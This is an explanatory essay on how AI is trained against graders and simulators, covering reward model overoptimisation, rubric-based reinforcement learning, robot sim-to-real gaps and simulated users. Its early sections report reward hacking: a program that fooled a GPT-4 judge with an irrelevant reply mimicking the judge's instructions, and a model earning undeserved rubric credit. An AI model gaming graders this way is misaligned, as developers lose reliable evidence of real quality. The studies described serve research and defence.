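In August 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had been developing a "universal verifier", a model that grades another model's answers during training and can consult various sources to check them. The report relied on unnamed people and linked the technique to GPT-5. It attracted attention because a grader that worked in every field would remove much of the advantage that mathematics and programming have over other fields.

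Much less is confirmed. In July 2025, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said publicly that the company had new techniques that made language models much better at hard-to-verify tasks. His example was an experimental model that had reached gold-medal standard on that year's olympiad problems by writing proofs several pages long. He did not say that the techniques included a universal verifier, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a design or error rates for one.

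An earlier OpenAI paper, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), describes training a small model to check a larger one's solutions. The problems were school mathematics with known answers, so the checker could learn which of its verdicts were right. If the reported verifier consults outside sources, it could catch mistakes like the aspirin for a child, because medical references already warn against giving it to children. Nothing in the report suggests it could determine the result of an experiment nobody has run.

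### What happens when training pushes on the grader

A grader can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail during training, because training searches for answers that score well. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the preferences of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate those preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller models.

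They tried both reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and the grader picks its favourite. The change in the true score followed two formulas:

- best-of-n: true gain = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: true gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the model's original ones. The constant α reflects how much the grader helps at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors outweigh that help. For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n.

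Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Picking the best of 10 answers gives a true gain of 0.83, and picking the best of about 150 gives 1.0, the maximum. Picking from 22,000 gives only 0.75, although the grader's score keeps rising. With so many answers to choose from, the highest-scoring one is more likely to be one that the grader badly overrates.

True quality rose further before declining when the reward model was larger or had more training data. The models tested are now old, and the "true" scores came from another model, so the constants shouldn't be applied to current systems. The experiments still show why a developer can't rely on a rising reward as evidence of improvement, and more recent work has found the same pattern with rubrics.

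Model judges can also approve answers with no content. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues describe a program that gave the same irrelevant reply to every question. The reply confused the judge by imitating the layout of its instructions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares pairs of answers, the program achieved a win rate of 86.5% after the standard adjustment for length.

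*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges comparing a response with the correct answer sometimes accepted one that was only a colon or an opening phrase, such as the "Thought Process:" that took over the outputs in the earlier experiment. Training a new judge on 20,000 examples of empty openings marked as wrong largely fixed this, but a model in training may find other tricks.

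### Reward hacking against rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three of the leading models of early 2026 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Whenever the training judge gave Qwen credit for a criterion it had previously failed, the researchers checked whether all three graders rejected that credit.

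With the weak judge, the share of undeserved new credits on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training. The reward kept climbing, but the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the share of undeserved credits stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still improving when training ended.

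Both judges made similar mistakes. Sometimes they accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. They also gave credit for claims the answer had only implied, or for material that was merely on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, so a more capable judge helps a great deal here.

A stronger judge helps much less with gaps in the rubric. The three panel models compared the original model with the one trained under the stronger judge. With the rubrics, the panel chose the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions, but without them it chose the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

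This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A longer answer can collect more of these points even if it also contains more false claims. A rubric writer can easily list facts that an answer should include, but cannot list every way it might be wrong. Gunjal's group had found that removing the penalties from its rubrics made no difference to the score, and suggested that models are poor at writing useful penalties.

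These results are limited because the panel consists of models, which might share a bias against long answers, and because each training configuration ran only once. The researchers also didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would solve the problem.

Developers are trying several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the criteria keep changing. It measures hacking by how far the training judge's score exceeds that of a stronger judge from another model family. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing faults in rubrics before training starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge so they can see when a model begins to exploit them. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that a warning sign in the model's own probabilities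 showed roughly when to stop training, without consulting the panel.

### Looking sound and working

Judging whether an answer looks sound means checking it against what people already know. A more capable judge is better at this and can detect a missing step, a contradiction or a dose that no textbook recommends. With good sources and enough time, it may eventually outperform most human experts. It could also help repair rubrics by suggesting criteria that their authors missed.

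A judge cannot know whether an answer would work when the result depends on facts that nobody has collected. It can still make a useful prediction, especially if it was trained on the outcomes of similar cases. For example, it might predict that the clearer of two appointment letters will do better, but the health service would still have to send the letters to find out whether it was right.

The heart drugs tested in the CAST trial would probably have passed any rubric cardiologists wrote in 1986, since many doctors already prescribed them to suppress extra heartbeats. A brilliant model judge might have flagged the lack of evidence that the drugs saved lives and recommended a trial, but it could not have determined that more patients would die on the drugs than on placebo. Once the results were published, even a mediocre judge with a search engine could have rejected the treatment.

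## When does practice in a physics simulator work in the real world?

A model judge can only compare a plan with what people already know, but a physics simulator can calculate the result of an action that nobody has tried. A developer can restart the simulator, run thousands of virtual robots at once and let them fall over without breaking anything. Robots could practise much as coding agents do, provided that what they learned still worked outside the simulator. Engineers use the term "sim-to-real gap" for any loss of performance when a robot moves from the simulator to the real world.

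### Walking and hammering

In March 2025 the robotics company Figure described how it had taught a humanoid robot to walk. A virtual copy of the robot made millions of attempts in a simulator, gathering years of practice in a few hours. Figure then loaded the trained network onto the real robot, which walked without further adjustment.

Timothy B. Lee, in a November 2026 essay for Understanding AI, contrasts this with hammering a nail. He quotes Brian Machado, head of the robotics company Bracket Bot, who explained that "the floor doesn't do anything". A floor stays where it is whatever the robot does, while a hammer can turn in the hand, and the hand, hammer and nail all push on one another. Lee thinks most valuable physical work is more like hammering. His other examples are a rope, a half-full glass of wine and a balloon, which he says nobody can yet simulate accurately enough to train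 a robot.

The hammering experiment he has in mind ran into two problems. According to Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything*, by Kai Williams, researchers in 2017 tried to train a simulated robot to hammer by trial and error. When they rewarded only complete success, it failed to learn, much as Verma's model learned nothing from a task far beyond its ability. With extra rewards for partial progress, it learned in 50 hours of training, and 25 human demonstrations cut that to about six. A perfect simulator would not have prevented the initial failure, because random movements almost never drive in a nail.

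The second problem was that the simulated robot trained on partial rewards held the hammer awkwardly. Williams thinks this grip would probably fail in reality, partly because the simulator didn't model friction perfectly, but no one measured such a failure on a real hand.

### Why contact is hard to compute

When two solid objects touch, their atoms repel one another, and microscopic bumps on their surfaces stick, bend and interlock. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, explain that simulating all this directly is impossible at the scale of a robot. Simulators use simpler rules that reproduce two effects: solid objects don't pass through each other, and sliding surfaces lose energy. A common rule for the first effect is

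gap ≥ 0, force ≥ 0, gap × force = 0

The product is zero only if the gap or the force is zero, so objects push on each other only when they touch. For friction, the usual rule is Coulomb's law:

sideways force ≤ μ × pressing force

The friction coefficient μ depends on the two surfaces. They stick while the sideways force is below the friction limit and slide when the force exceeds it.

Suppose a robot holds a 0.6 kg hammer, which weighs 5.9 newtons (N), upright between two fingers that each press with 6.5 N. If μ is 0.5 in the simulator, the grip can support 2 × 0.5 × 6.5 = 6.5 N, so the simulated hammer stays put. If the real μ is 0.4, the same grip can support only 5.2 N, so an error of 0.1 in μ is enough to make the real hammer slip.

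Walking leaves more room for error. If a foot pushes sideways with 30% as much force as it presses down, it won't slip on any floor where μ is above 0.3, so it doesn't matter whether the simulator uses 0.8 or 0.6. A robot can also recover from a small slip by moving its other foot, but it may not be able to reach a hammer it has dropped. Some floors leave less room, though. The carpet that tripped Fauna's robot may have caught its feet when they brushed the ground and needed to slide.

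These rules are easy to apply to a single contact, but a hand holding a hammer has many, and the force at each affects the others. The combined equations are generally nonconvex, so a method that improves its answer step by step can get stuck on a wrong one. Many simulators solve an easier, convex version instead. This may make a sliding object rise slightly off the surface, or make an object that should stay still slowly creep. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) compares the common methods and finds that some of these approximations can severely widen the gap between simulation and reality.

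Sometimes a simulator's equations don't determine a single set of forces. If a rigid table stands on a rigid floor, the equations allow many ways of dividing its weight among four legs, and the result depends on which one the software happens to find. The software also has to work out where objects touch. Beker and colleagues cite a test of eight methods for doing this, none of which gave correct contacts in every case.

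Simulators leave out other effects to save computation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) notes that real friction changes with sliding speed, joints have slack, and parts wear out. A battery's voltage also drops under load, so the motors may be weakest when the robot needs to move quickly. Simulators also approximate time by calculating motion in small steps. A hammer blow may last only about a millisecond, while MuJoCo, a widely used simulator, updates every two milliseconds by default.

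A simulator has to calculate far more for cloth and liquids than for rigid objects. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block. A towel modelled as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500 numbers for its position alone, and as it folds, any of about 3 million pairs of points might touch. Dividing a 200 ml glass of wine into one-millimetre cubes gives 200,000 cubes, and halving their width multiplies that by eight. More computing power can handle the extra calculations, but it can't supply a property that the simulator leaves out. The newsletter *Fifty Failures a Day* contrasts a simulated towel, which is a tidy mesh of triangles, with real terry cloth, which bunches, clings and gets heavy when damp.

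Even good simulation software needs the right physical values. In Understanding Robots, the roboticist Chris Paxton writes that he has to get friction, masses and contacts right, and that this gets harder as he scales up a simulation. *RoboSimStudio* (2026) describes a tool that makes the work faster. Its users run a task, compare the simulated movement with the real one, and adjust the contact and material settings until the two look alike, although movements that look alike can still involve different forces. The developers built 18 simulations this way, including ones with cables, cloth and soft objects.

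### How much a small error can cost

Reinforcement learning researchers have a formula for how much an inaccurate simulator can hurt a policy's performance. It applies to a policy that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. To make later rewards count for less, it multiplies a reward one step away by a discount factor g, a reward two steps away by g², and so on. If g is 0.99, a policy that receives a reward of 1 at every step gets a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100.

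The simulator's error, e, is the L1 distance between its predictions and reality. To find it, list every possible next state, take the difference between its real and simulated probabilities, and add up the differences. If e is the largest such distance for any state and the simulator gives the right rewards, the policy's predicted total can be wrong by at most

g × e ÷ (2(1 − g)²)

For g = 0.99 and e = 0.01, this is 0.0099 ÷ 0.0002 = 49.5 out of a possible 100. An error of 0.01 per step could therefore make the predicted score too high or too low by about half the maximum.

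This result, the simulation lemma, gives a ceiling on the error, and real errors may be far smaller. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that the ceiling is higher than it needs to be. The original proof in effect lets the simulator go wrong again on probability that it has already misplaced. They replace it with

1 ÷ (1 − g) − 1 ÷ (1 − g(1 − e/2))

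which gives 33.1 for the same numbers. No lower ceiling is possible, because they also construct a case that reaches it.

For example, a robot might earn 1 for every step it holds a tray and nothing after dropping it. In the simulator it never drops the tray, but in reality it has a 0.5% chance of doing so at each step. The simulator's probabilities of holding and dropping the tray are each off by 0.005, so e is 0.01. The simulator predicts a total of 100, while the real robot averages 66.9. The gap is this large because the robot can't pick the tray up again, so the chance of a drop at each step lowers the expected reward from every later step.

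Shorter tasks are affected much less. With g = 0.9, which gives weight to roughly the next ten steps instead of the next hundred, the exact ceiling is 0.43 out of a possible 10, or about 4%. The ceiling in the original lemma grows with the square of this horizon (*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). A policy that can recover from mistakes is also likely to do better than the worst case.

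### Why training finds the errors

The formula covers any fixed policy, including one chosen without using the simulator. Training in the simulator makes the problem worse because it searches for policies that score highly there. Suppose a simulator rates 1,000 ways of holding a hammer. It is accurate for 990 of them, none of which works more than 80% of the time. For the other ten, it overestimates friction and predicts certain success, though all ten would fail. A search for the highest score will pick one of those ten, even though the simulator is accurate for 99% of the grips.

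Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe the same problem for simulators learned from data. Developers usually train these simulators to predict well on average, but a policy can exploit a single badly predicted situation if it can reach it repeatedly. The policy may also lead the robot into situations that the data never covered. Lobel and Parr show that a policy optimal in the simulator can fall short of the best real-world policy by up to twice the prediction error, because the simulator may overrate the chosen policy and also underrate the best one.

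Reward models fail in a similar way, but a physics simulator can fail even when its definition of success is perfect, because it can predict the wrong outcome.

Dann and colleagues propose training a simulator against an opponent. The opponent looks for the policy whose simulated and real results differ most, and the simulator then learns to reduce that difference:

minimise over simulators [ maximum over policies of |real value − simulated value| ]

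In experiments, the method cut the prediction error in the situations that mattered most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. It shows developers where to collect more real data, but they still have to collect it. IndustReal, a 2023 NVIDIA system for assembling parts, uses a simpler safeguard, giving less weight in training to attempts where simulated parts overlap in ways that solid objects can't.

### Four remedies and their results

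A developer who doesn't know the exact friction can train on many possible values. In this method, called domain randomisation, each practice run uses a different combination of friction, mass, lighting or other properties, and the developer looks for a policy that does well on average. If μ varied between 0.3 and 0.7 in the hammer example, a grip of 10 N would hold in every run. The drawback is that the policy may grip more firmly than necessary to be safe, and the same grip might crush a strawberry.

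OpenAI measured the benefit of randomisation in 2018 with a robot hand that turned a block to one target position after another. In ten trials on the real hand, a policy trained with randomisation reached a median of 13 targets in a row, compared with zero for a policy trained without it. Turning a block in the fingers involves constant contact, so Lee's contrast between walking and handling objects isn't absolute. However, the block was rigid, and success didn't depend on how hard the hand squeezed it.

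Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) have since used randomisation on a much larger scale, generating 5,704 hours of simulated practice in 94,200 different environments. The resulting model could put an apple on a plate with a real robot. Ranjay Krishna, who helped supervise the project, told Williams that enough variety could overcome the sim-to-real gap. But the team tested only rigid and jointed objects, and left cloth, rope, food, liquids and tight insertions as open problems. According to Understanding AI, most of the experts Williams interviewed were less optimistic.

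Another remedy is to measure the real machine. In a 2019 *Science Robotics* paper, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues did this for a four-legged robot whose motors were hard to describe in equations. They recorded the motors for less than four minutes, collecting over a million samples, and trained a small network to predict the force each motor would produce. They then added this network to the simulator and trained a policy there that made the real robot run 25% faster than its previous record.

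Fitting the simulator's parameters works less well for contact. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) argues that adjusting a few of them, such as friction and mass, can't correct errors that depend on exactly how the objects are touching. Its method trains a network on real contact data to correct the simulator's predictions. *ConCent* (2026) uses much less real data. It learns how the parts behave where they touch from a single demonstration on the robot, then keeps the policy close to that behaviour during training in the simulator. On a task of picking up and inserting a part, policies trained this way transferred to the real robot more reliably than policies trained without that restriction.

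Developers can also mix simulated and real examples. Abhiram Maddukuri and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding simulated data to real demonstrations improved robots' real-world performance by an average of 38%, even when the simulated scenes looked noticeably different from the real ones. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, says simulation works best for teaching a model general skills, which developers then refine with data that closely matches the robot and the task.

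Finally, a robot can use real-world data to correct what it learned in the simulator. In one version, called residual learning, the policy trained in simulation proposes a movement, and a second network, trained on the real robot, adds a small adjustment. A correction may need little real data. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had trained a racing drone called Swift in a simulator, recorded how its real flights differed, added those differences to the simulator and continued training. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Air is hard to simulate, but a drone in flight touches nothing else and can correct its course many times a second.

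Another approach makes exact forces less important. *TDC* (2026) describes earlier robots that learned positions in simulation and then used springy control on the real machine, so that a small misalignment produced a gentle push instead of a jam. In the paper's own method, the policy chooses the direction of the force and a person sets the strength.

The right remedy depends on what is wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) divides the gap into several kinds, which the following examples illustrate:

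| What is wrong | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| A number | The hammer's handle is more slippery than in the simulator | Measure it, or train on a range |
| A missing mechanism | The simulated towel can't get damp | Add the mechanism, or learn it from real data |
| The sensor readings | A depth camera fails on shiny metal | Simulate the failure, or vary the images |
| The range of situations | The robot meets a new kind of carpet | Practise in more varied places |
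| The definition of success | A plug reaches the right depth but falls out | Compare simulated successes with real ones |

Randomisation alone can't fix the second or the last of these. A developer could try every possible value of friction without simulating a damp towel. If the simulator counts a loose plug as a success, further practice will train the robot to leave plugs loose.

The range of tasks that transfer is growing. Writing for NVIDIA, Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that robotics researchers are moving on from walking to aligning gears and connecting cables in simulation. Docca also says that NVIDIA's tools can now model cloth, cables and a strawberry deforming in a robot's grip, and that the company MicroAGI used them to train a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables. NVIDIA is describing its own products, but the report suggests that Lee's list of objects that can't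 be simulated will get shorter. Aljalbout and colleagues also list assembly among the skills that have already transferred. Getting a cable into a socket is still much easier than tying a rope into a particular knot.

### Simulators learned from video

A developer can train a model on recordings of towels instead of writing equations for a towel. Such a model, called a learned world model, predicts what a camera will see next. A typical training step adds random noise to the later frames of a video clip and trains a network to recover those frames from the earlier ones. For a robot, the network also receives the recorded movement commands, so it learns what each action leads to. To simulate a task, the model generates a few frames, the robot's policy chooses an action based on them, and the model generates the next few.

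Online video is plentiful but doesn't include those commands. The roboticist Ken Goldberg, quoted in Scientific American, says that pictures of people doing things don't reveal the detailed motions involved. Forces are even harder to see. A hand gripping a cup with 5 N of force may look the same as one gripping it with 15 N until the cup slips or cracks. Developers therefore usually add recordings from robots, which are much scarcer than video.

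Google DeepMind's Genie models generate scenes that a user can explore. Google DeepMind (2025) listed a limited range of actions as a weakness of Genie 3. Genie 4, released in October 2026, can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* in The Indian Express. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes an early robotics experiment in which a language model plans a task and sends each step to Genie as a text caption. A caption like "pick up the cup" doesn't specify the angle of each joint or the strength of the grip. A robot could use such scenes to practise recognising objects and ordering the steps of a task, but not to learn how hard to squeeze. DeepMind also warns that details can drift and objects may not persist as a simulation goes on.

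NVIDIA's Cosmos models are aimed more directly at robots. The release described in *Cosmos 3* (2026) includes a model for controlling a robot arm and several synthetic datasets covering robots, driving, warehouses and physical interactions. In November NVIDIA (2026) added models for interactive simulation. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026) describes two of them. With Sim-Transfer, an ordinary physics simulator calculates the contacts and the network only makes the result look like real camera footage. Sim-Bimanual instead predicts the footage directly from 59 joint values.

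Predicting everything from joint values avoids writing equations, but mistakes build up because each new frame depends on earlier generated ones. A finger drawn two millimetres too far left may miss the cup a second later. NVIDIA reduces this drift by also training the network on its own generated frames, so it learns to continue from imperfect images. O'Shei still considers the physics simulator far more reliable for testing robots. But Sim-Transfer mainly improves what the robot sees, and any errors in the contact equations remain.

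### Policies trained inside learned models

Some policies trained partly in a learned model have worked on real robots. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Philipp Wu and colleagues had a four-legged robot collect experience in the real world while its policy got extra practice in a model learned from that experience. In an hour, the robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk. The model predicted a compressed description of the situation rather than detailed video, and it covered only that robot and its surroundings.

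Models trained on video can cover more situations. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) on over a million hours of online video, then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot uses the model to predict the results of possible movements, then chooses the movements whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. Meta reported that robot arms in laboratories that had contributed no training data succeeded 65–80% of the time at picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down.

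Yanjiang Guo and colleagues introduced Ctrl-World in 2025 and used it to produce practice examples. They ran an existing robot policy inside the model, kept the attempts that succeeded there and trained the policy on them. They reported that this raised the policy's success rate on unfamiliar tasks by 44.7 percentage points. The gain was so large partly because the policy could already make the movements it needed but often used them wrongly when given new instructions. As with the invented medical cases earlier, practice can bring out an ability that a model has already learned from its original data.

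NVIDIA's GR00T 2 instead uses a world model as the starting point for the policy itself. The company built it on Cosmos and trained it on robot and human data, including 100,000 hours of first-person video. Docca reports an average success rate of 71% across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five. With no demonstrations, it completed 40 of the 50 at least once. These are the company's figures, and completing a task once is a low standard. Going from one demonstration to five still removed more than four fifths of the failures, so a little data about the particular task helped a lot.

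### Testing robots inside learned models

Other developers use world models to replace slow trials on real robots. They run several policies in the model and compare the predicted success rates with real ones. They usually measure the agreement with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and real rates lie exactly on a rising straight line.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports one of the best results. Its model generated video of six policies in 90 sessions each, and GPT-5 classified each attempt in the video as a success or failure. The resulting success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. However, the model received the whole sequence of actions for each session, so the policies didn't choose actions based on its generated images. In a full simulation, a wrong image can lead the policy to a different action, which makes the next image less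 accurate too.

*PlayWorld* (2026) describes a model that learned from a robot playing with objects by itself, which produces many more slips and failures than human demonstrations. Policies' results inside the model had a correlation of 0.877 with their real results. That comparison used only 20 real attempts per policy, so chance alone could move a 50% success rate by 11 points in either direction. *Physical Canvas* (2026) combines vision with touch. Adding training about the physical state of the scene raised its average correlation with real results from 0.602 to 0.885. The gain was smallest for handling a Rubik's Cube, which the model already predicted well, and large for a test tube.

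A high correlation doesn't mean the predictions are accurate. If a model added 20 points to every policy's real success rate, the correlation would still be 1. Learned models tend to overestimate success rates. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it compared made tasks easier than they were in reality.

The excess comes largely from failures that the model turns into successes. Robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations, so when a gripper closes beside a cup, the most familiar continuation is a video of the cup rising. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured this by comparing predictions with results from an ordinary simulator. For the earlier models it tested, the relationship was roughly

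predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

A policy that really succeeded 10% of the time would appear to succeed 18% of the time, while one that really succeeded 90% of the time would appear to succeed 91% of the time. The overestimate is therefore larger for bad policies. DreamTrue's own training reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

*ProWorld* (2026) addresses the same problem by adding failed attempts from a conventional physics simulator to the training data. The model therefore learns about failure partly from the equations it was supposed to improve on. This is sensible because a rough simulator may be good enough to show that a gripper has missed a cup, even if it can't predict exactly how a towel will fold.

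A model may also be unreliable outside the conditions in which it was checked. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may incorrectly evaluate a policy that enters new situations or exploits a flaw in the generated video. Training a policy inside the model makes both more likely. Good results from checking the model on six existing policies are therefore weaker evidence that it will correctly evaluate a seventh that was trained over a million attempts to score well in the model.

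### How far real data can stretch

Learned world models reduce the need for real data but don't remove it. A million hours of video can teach a model that cups fall and towels fold, so that it needs only tens of hours of robot recordings to connect those events with movements. For a new object, a few demonstrations may be enough. But if a handle is unlike anything in the data, the only way to learn its friction is to touch it, however much video the model generates.

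How much real data a robot needs also depends on how reliable it has to be. *Fifty Failures a Day* points out that a warehouse robot with a 95% success rate, used a thousand times a day, fails 50 times, and a person has to sort out each failure. Warehouses want 99.9%. A world model whose estimates are off by an average of seven points can help a developer discard a policy that works half the time, but it can't distinguish 95% from 99.9%. By the rule used for driverless cars, showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 real attempts without a failure. At 67 seconds per attempt, the RoboDojo bench would need 56 hours to test a single task.

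## Can simulated people and workplaces stand in for real ones?

Much office work happens inside computer programs, which developers can copy, so simulating it avoids many of the difficulties of simulating physical work. But it also depends on customers, colleagues and suppliers, and developers have no code to copy for how those people behave.

### Copying the software

As Patel pointed out, a live shop would block a thousand agents that tried to practise on its checkout. Even if the shop allowed it, each order would charge a card and remove an item from stock. The price or page layout might also change between attempts, so two agents could get different results even if they did the same thing.

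Developers therefore build copies. A copied online shop has product pages, a basket, a checkout and a database, but takes no money and sends no goods. Software resets the database before each attempt and afterwards checks whether it contains the right order. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel complains that cloning programs such as Slack and Gmail still takes a lot of labour.

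Some of that labour is already automatic. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent, describes an agent that operates a computer through its screen, and a pipeline that builds office tasks for it to practise on:

1. A language model reads an instruction and works out which files the task needs.
2. It looks for suitable files in a collection of real documents, spreadsheets and images, and writes code to create any that are missing.
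3. Software loads the files onto a virtual computer and sets up the programs.
4. The set-up code varies details such as the wallpaper and desktop layout, so the agent doesn't come to rely on them.

Tencent's team prefers real files because model-written files tend to be short and similar, and may contain placeholders. An agent trained only on tidy ten-row spreadsheets may fail on a real one with merged cells and three date formats.

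### Testing the checks

Each task also needs a verifier, which inspects the computer after the agent has finished. Tencent's pipeline keeps a task only if its verifier, R, satisfies

R(starting state) = 0 and R(finished state) = 1

Suppose the task is to move all unpaid invoices into an existing folder called "Overdue". A verifier that checks only whether the folder exists would return 1 before the agent had done anything, so the pipeline would reject that verifier.

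A verifier can satisfy this rule and still be wrong. The pipeline therefore has one model prepare the starting and finished states and another write the verifier from the task description, so the states and the verifier are less likely to reflect the same misunderstanding. It then tests the verifier on two more outcomes. The verifier is too lenient if it accepts a plausible but wrong outcome, such as a folder that also holds the paid invoices, and too strict if it rejects a correct outcome reached differently, perhaps by copying the invoices and deleting the originals. Attempts by real agents reveal further faults, which the pipeline tries to repair.

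The resulting 27-billion-parameter model fully completed 41.0% of 100 long office tasks, compared with 23.3% for the model it was built from. Some failures had little to do with skill, because instructions often leave out a workplace's own habits, such as how it names files or which template it uses. On 33 of the tasks, showing the agent one demonstration raised its success rate from 17.2% to 35.4%. But each demonstration was a successful attempt at the same task, so this doesn't show how well an agent would learn an office's habits from related work.

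Even a careful copy can differ from the original in several ways. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) sorts the differences into four groups, which an agent booking a venue might meet as follows:

- Observation: the live site covers the calendar with an advert.
- Action: the site asks for a code sent to somebody's phone.
- Transition: another customer takes the last free evening while the agent is comparing prices.
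- Reward: the booking goes through, but the client dislikes the room.

According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), developers often fail to model delays, changing interfaces and users' behaviour well enough.

### Websites imitated by a language model

A developer can also have a language model simulate the website instead of copying it. If the agent searches for blue running shoes under $50, the model writes the list of products that might appear, and if the agent clicks on one, the model writes the next page.

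Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, built a system of this kind called DreamGym. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on public recordings of agents at work, with written explanations of why each action led to its result. At every step, the model receives the task, the history so far and a few similar recorded examples. It generates reasoning about what the agent's action would do, then outputs the next state and whether the agent has succeeded. It also generates variations on tasks that the agent completes only some of the time.

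The researchers then tested the agents in the original environments. The table gives success rates for agents built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained with GRPO, where a step is one action and its result:

| Test environment | 80,000 steps in the original | Imitation only | Imitation, then 5,000 steps in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 65.0% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 70.9% | 66.3% | 75.9% |
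| WebArena (several kinds of website) | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.7% |

On the WebShop shopping task, practice in the imitation was almost as useful as practice in the original, and it prepared agents well for a short period in the original. On WebArena, which is hard to reset and run at scale, the best agent still failed more than 85% of the time. The original environments are also simulations. WebShop is a research copy of a shop, so although these gains show that skill can transfer from an imitation to that copy, they don't show that it would transfer to a live shop.

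Chen and her co-authors argue that practice doesn't have to be perfectly realistic as long as it is varied and actions have sensible consequences. That seems right for general skills such as narrowing a search. But an agent can't learn from a simulation that one airline's refund form rejects hyphenated surnames unless that fact is already in a recording or document.

Errors also build up over a long task, as they do in a physics simulator. If the model gets each step right 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, only 55% of 30-step attempts will be free of mistakes (0.98³⁰). *EnvSimBench* (2026) measures such mistakes by running the same action in a real program and comparing the results. It notes that simulations of environments with unwritten rules, or with no program to compare against, need separate checks. These environments include most dealings with people.

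### Simulated customers

When Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse robot in simulation, the simulated workers always walked to the nearest robot, unlike real workers. Understanding Robots reports that this slight mismatch had a huge effect on how well the company's algorithms performed.

Developers of customer-service agents usually have a language model play the customer, and the model can say almost anything in that role. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 31 such simulators with 451 people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). The people played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a standard test, and dealt with the same agent as the simulators.

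The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They were polite, wrote alike and tended to give all their details at once, and when the agent made a mistake they tried something else instead of complaining. With many of them, the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. They also rated the agent too generously afterwards. GPT-5.1, for example, overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale.

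To compare behaviour, the researchers scored each habit by

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

where M is how often the simulator shows it and H is how often people do. If people complained in 20% of conversations and the simulator in 5%, the similarity would be 100 × 10 ÷ 25 = 40. Averaged with measures of success rates and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

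More capable models weren't reliably more realistic as customers. GPT-5 scored 72.4, below the older and weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7, and four models specially trained to imitate users scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The people in the study were also acting. They followed written instructions and had no real flight at stake, so real customers might be even less cooperative.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated customers made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks but too bad on the hardest ones, so a developer can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American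 English and Indian English. An agent trained only on simulated customers could therefore work worst for those speakers.

### What two hours of interview can predict

A simulated person might be more realistic if the model knew a lot about someone real. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested this on 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours on their lives and opinions. The participants then answered survey questions, played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. They repeated these measures two weeks later.

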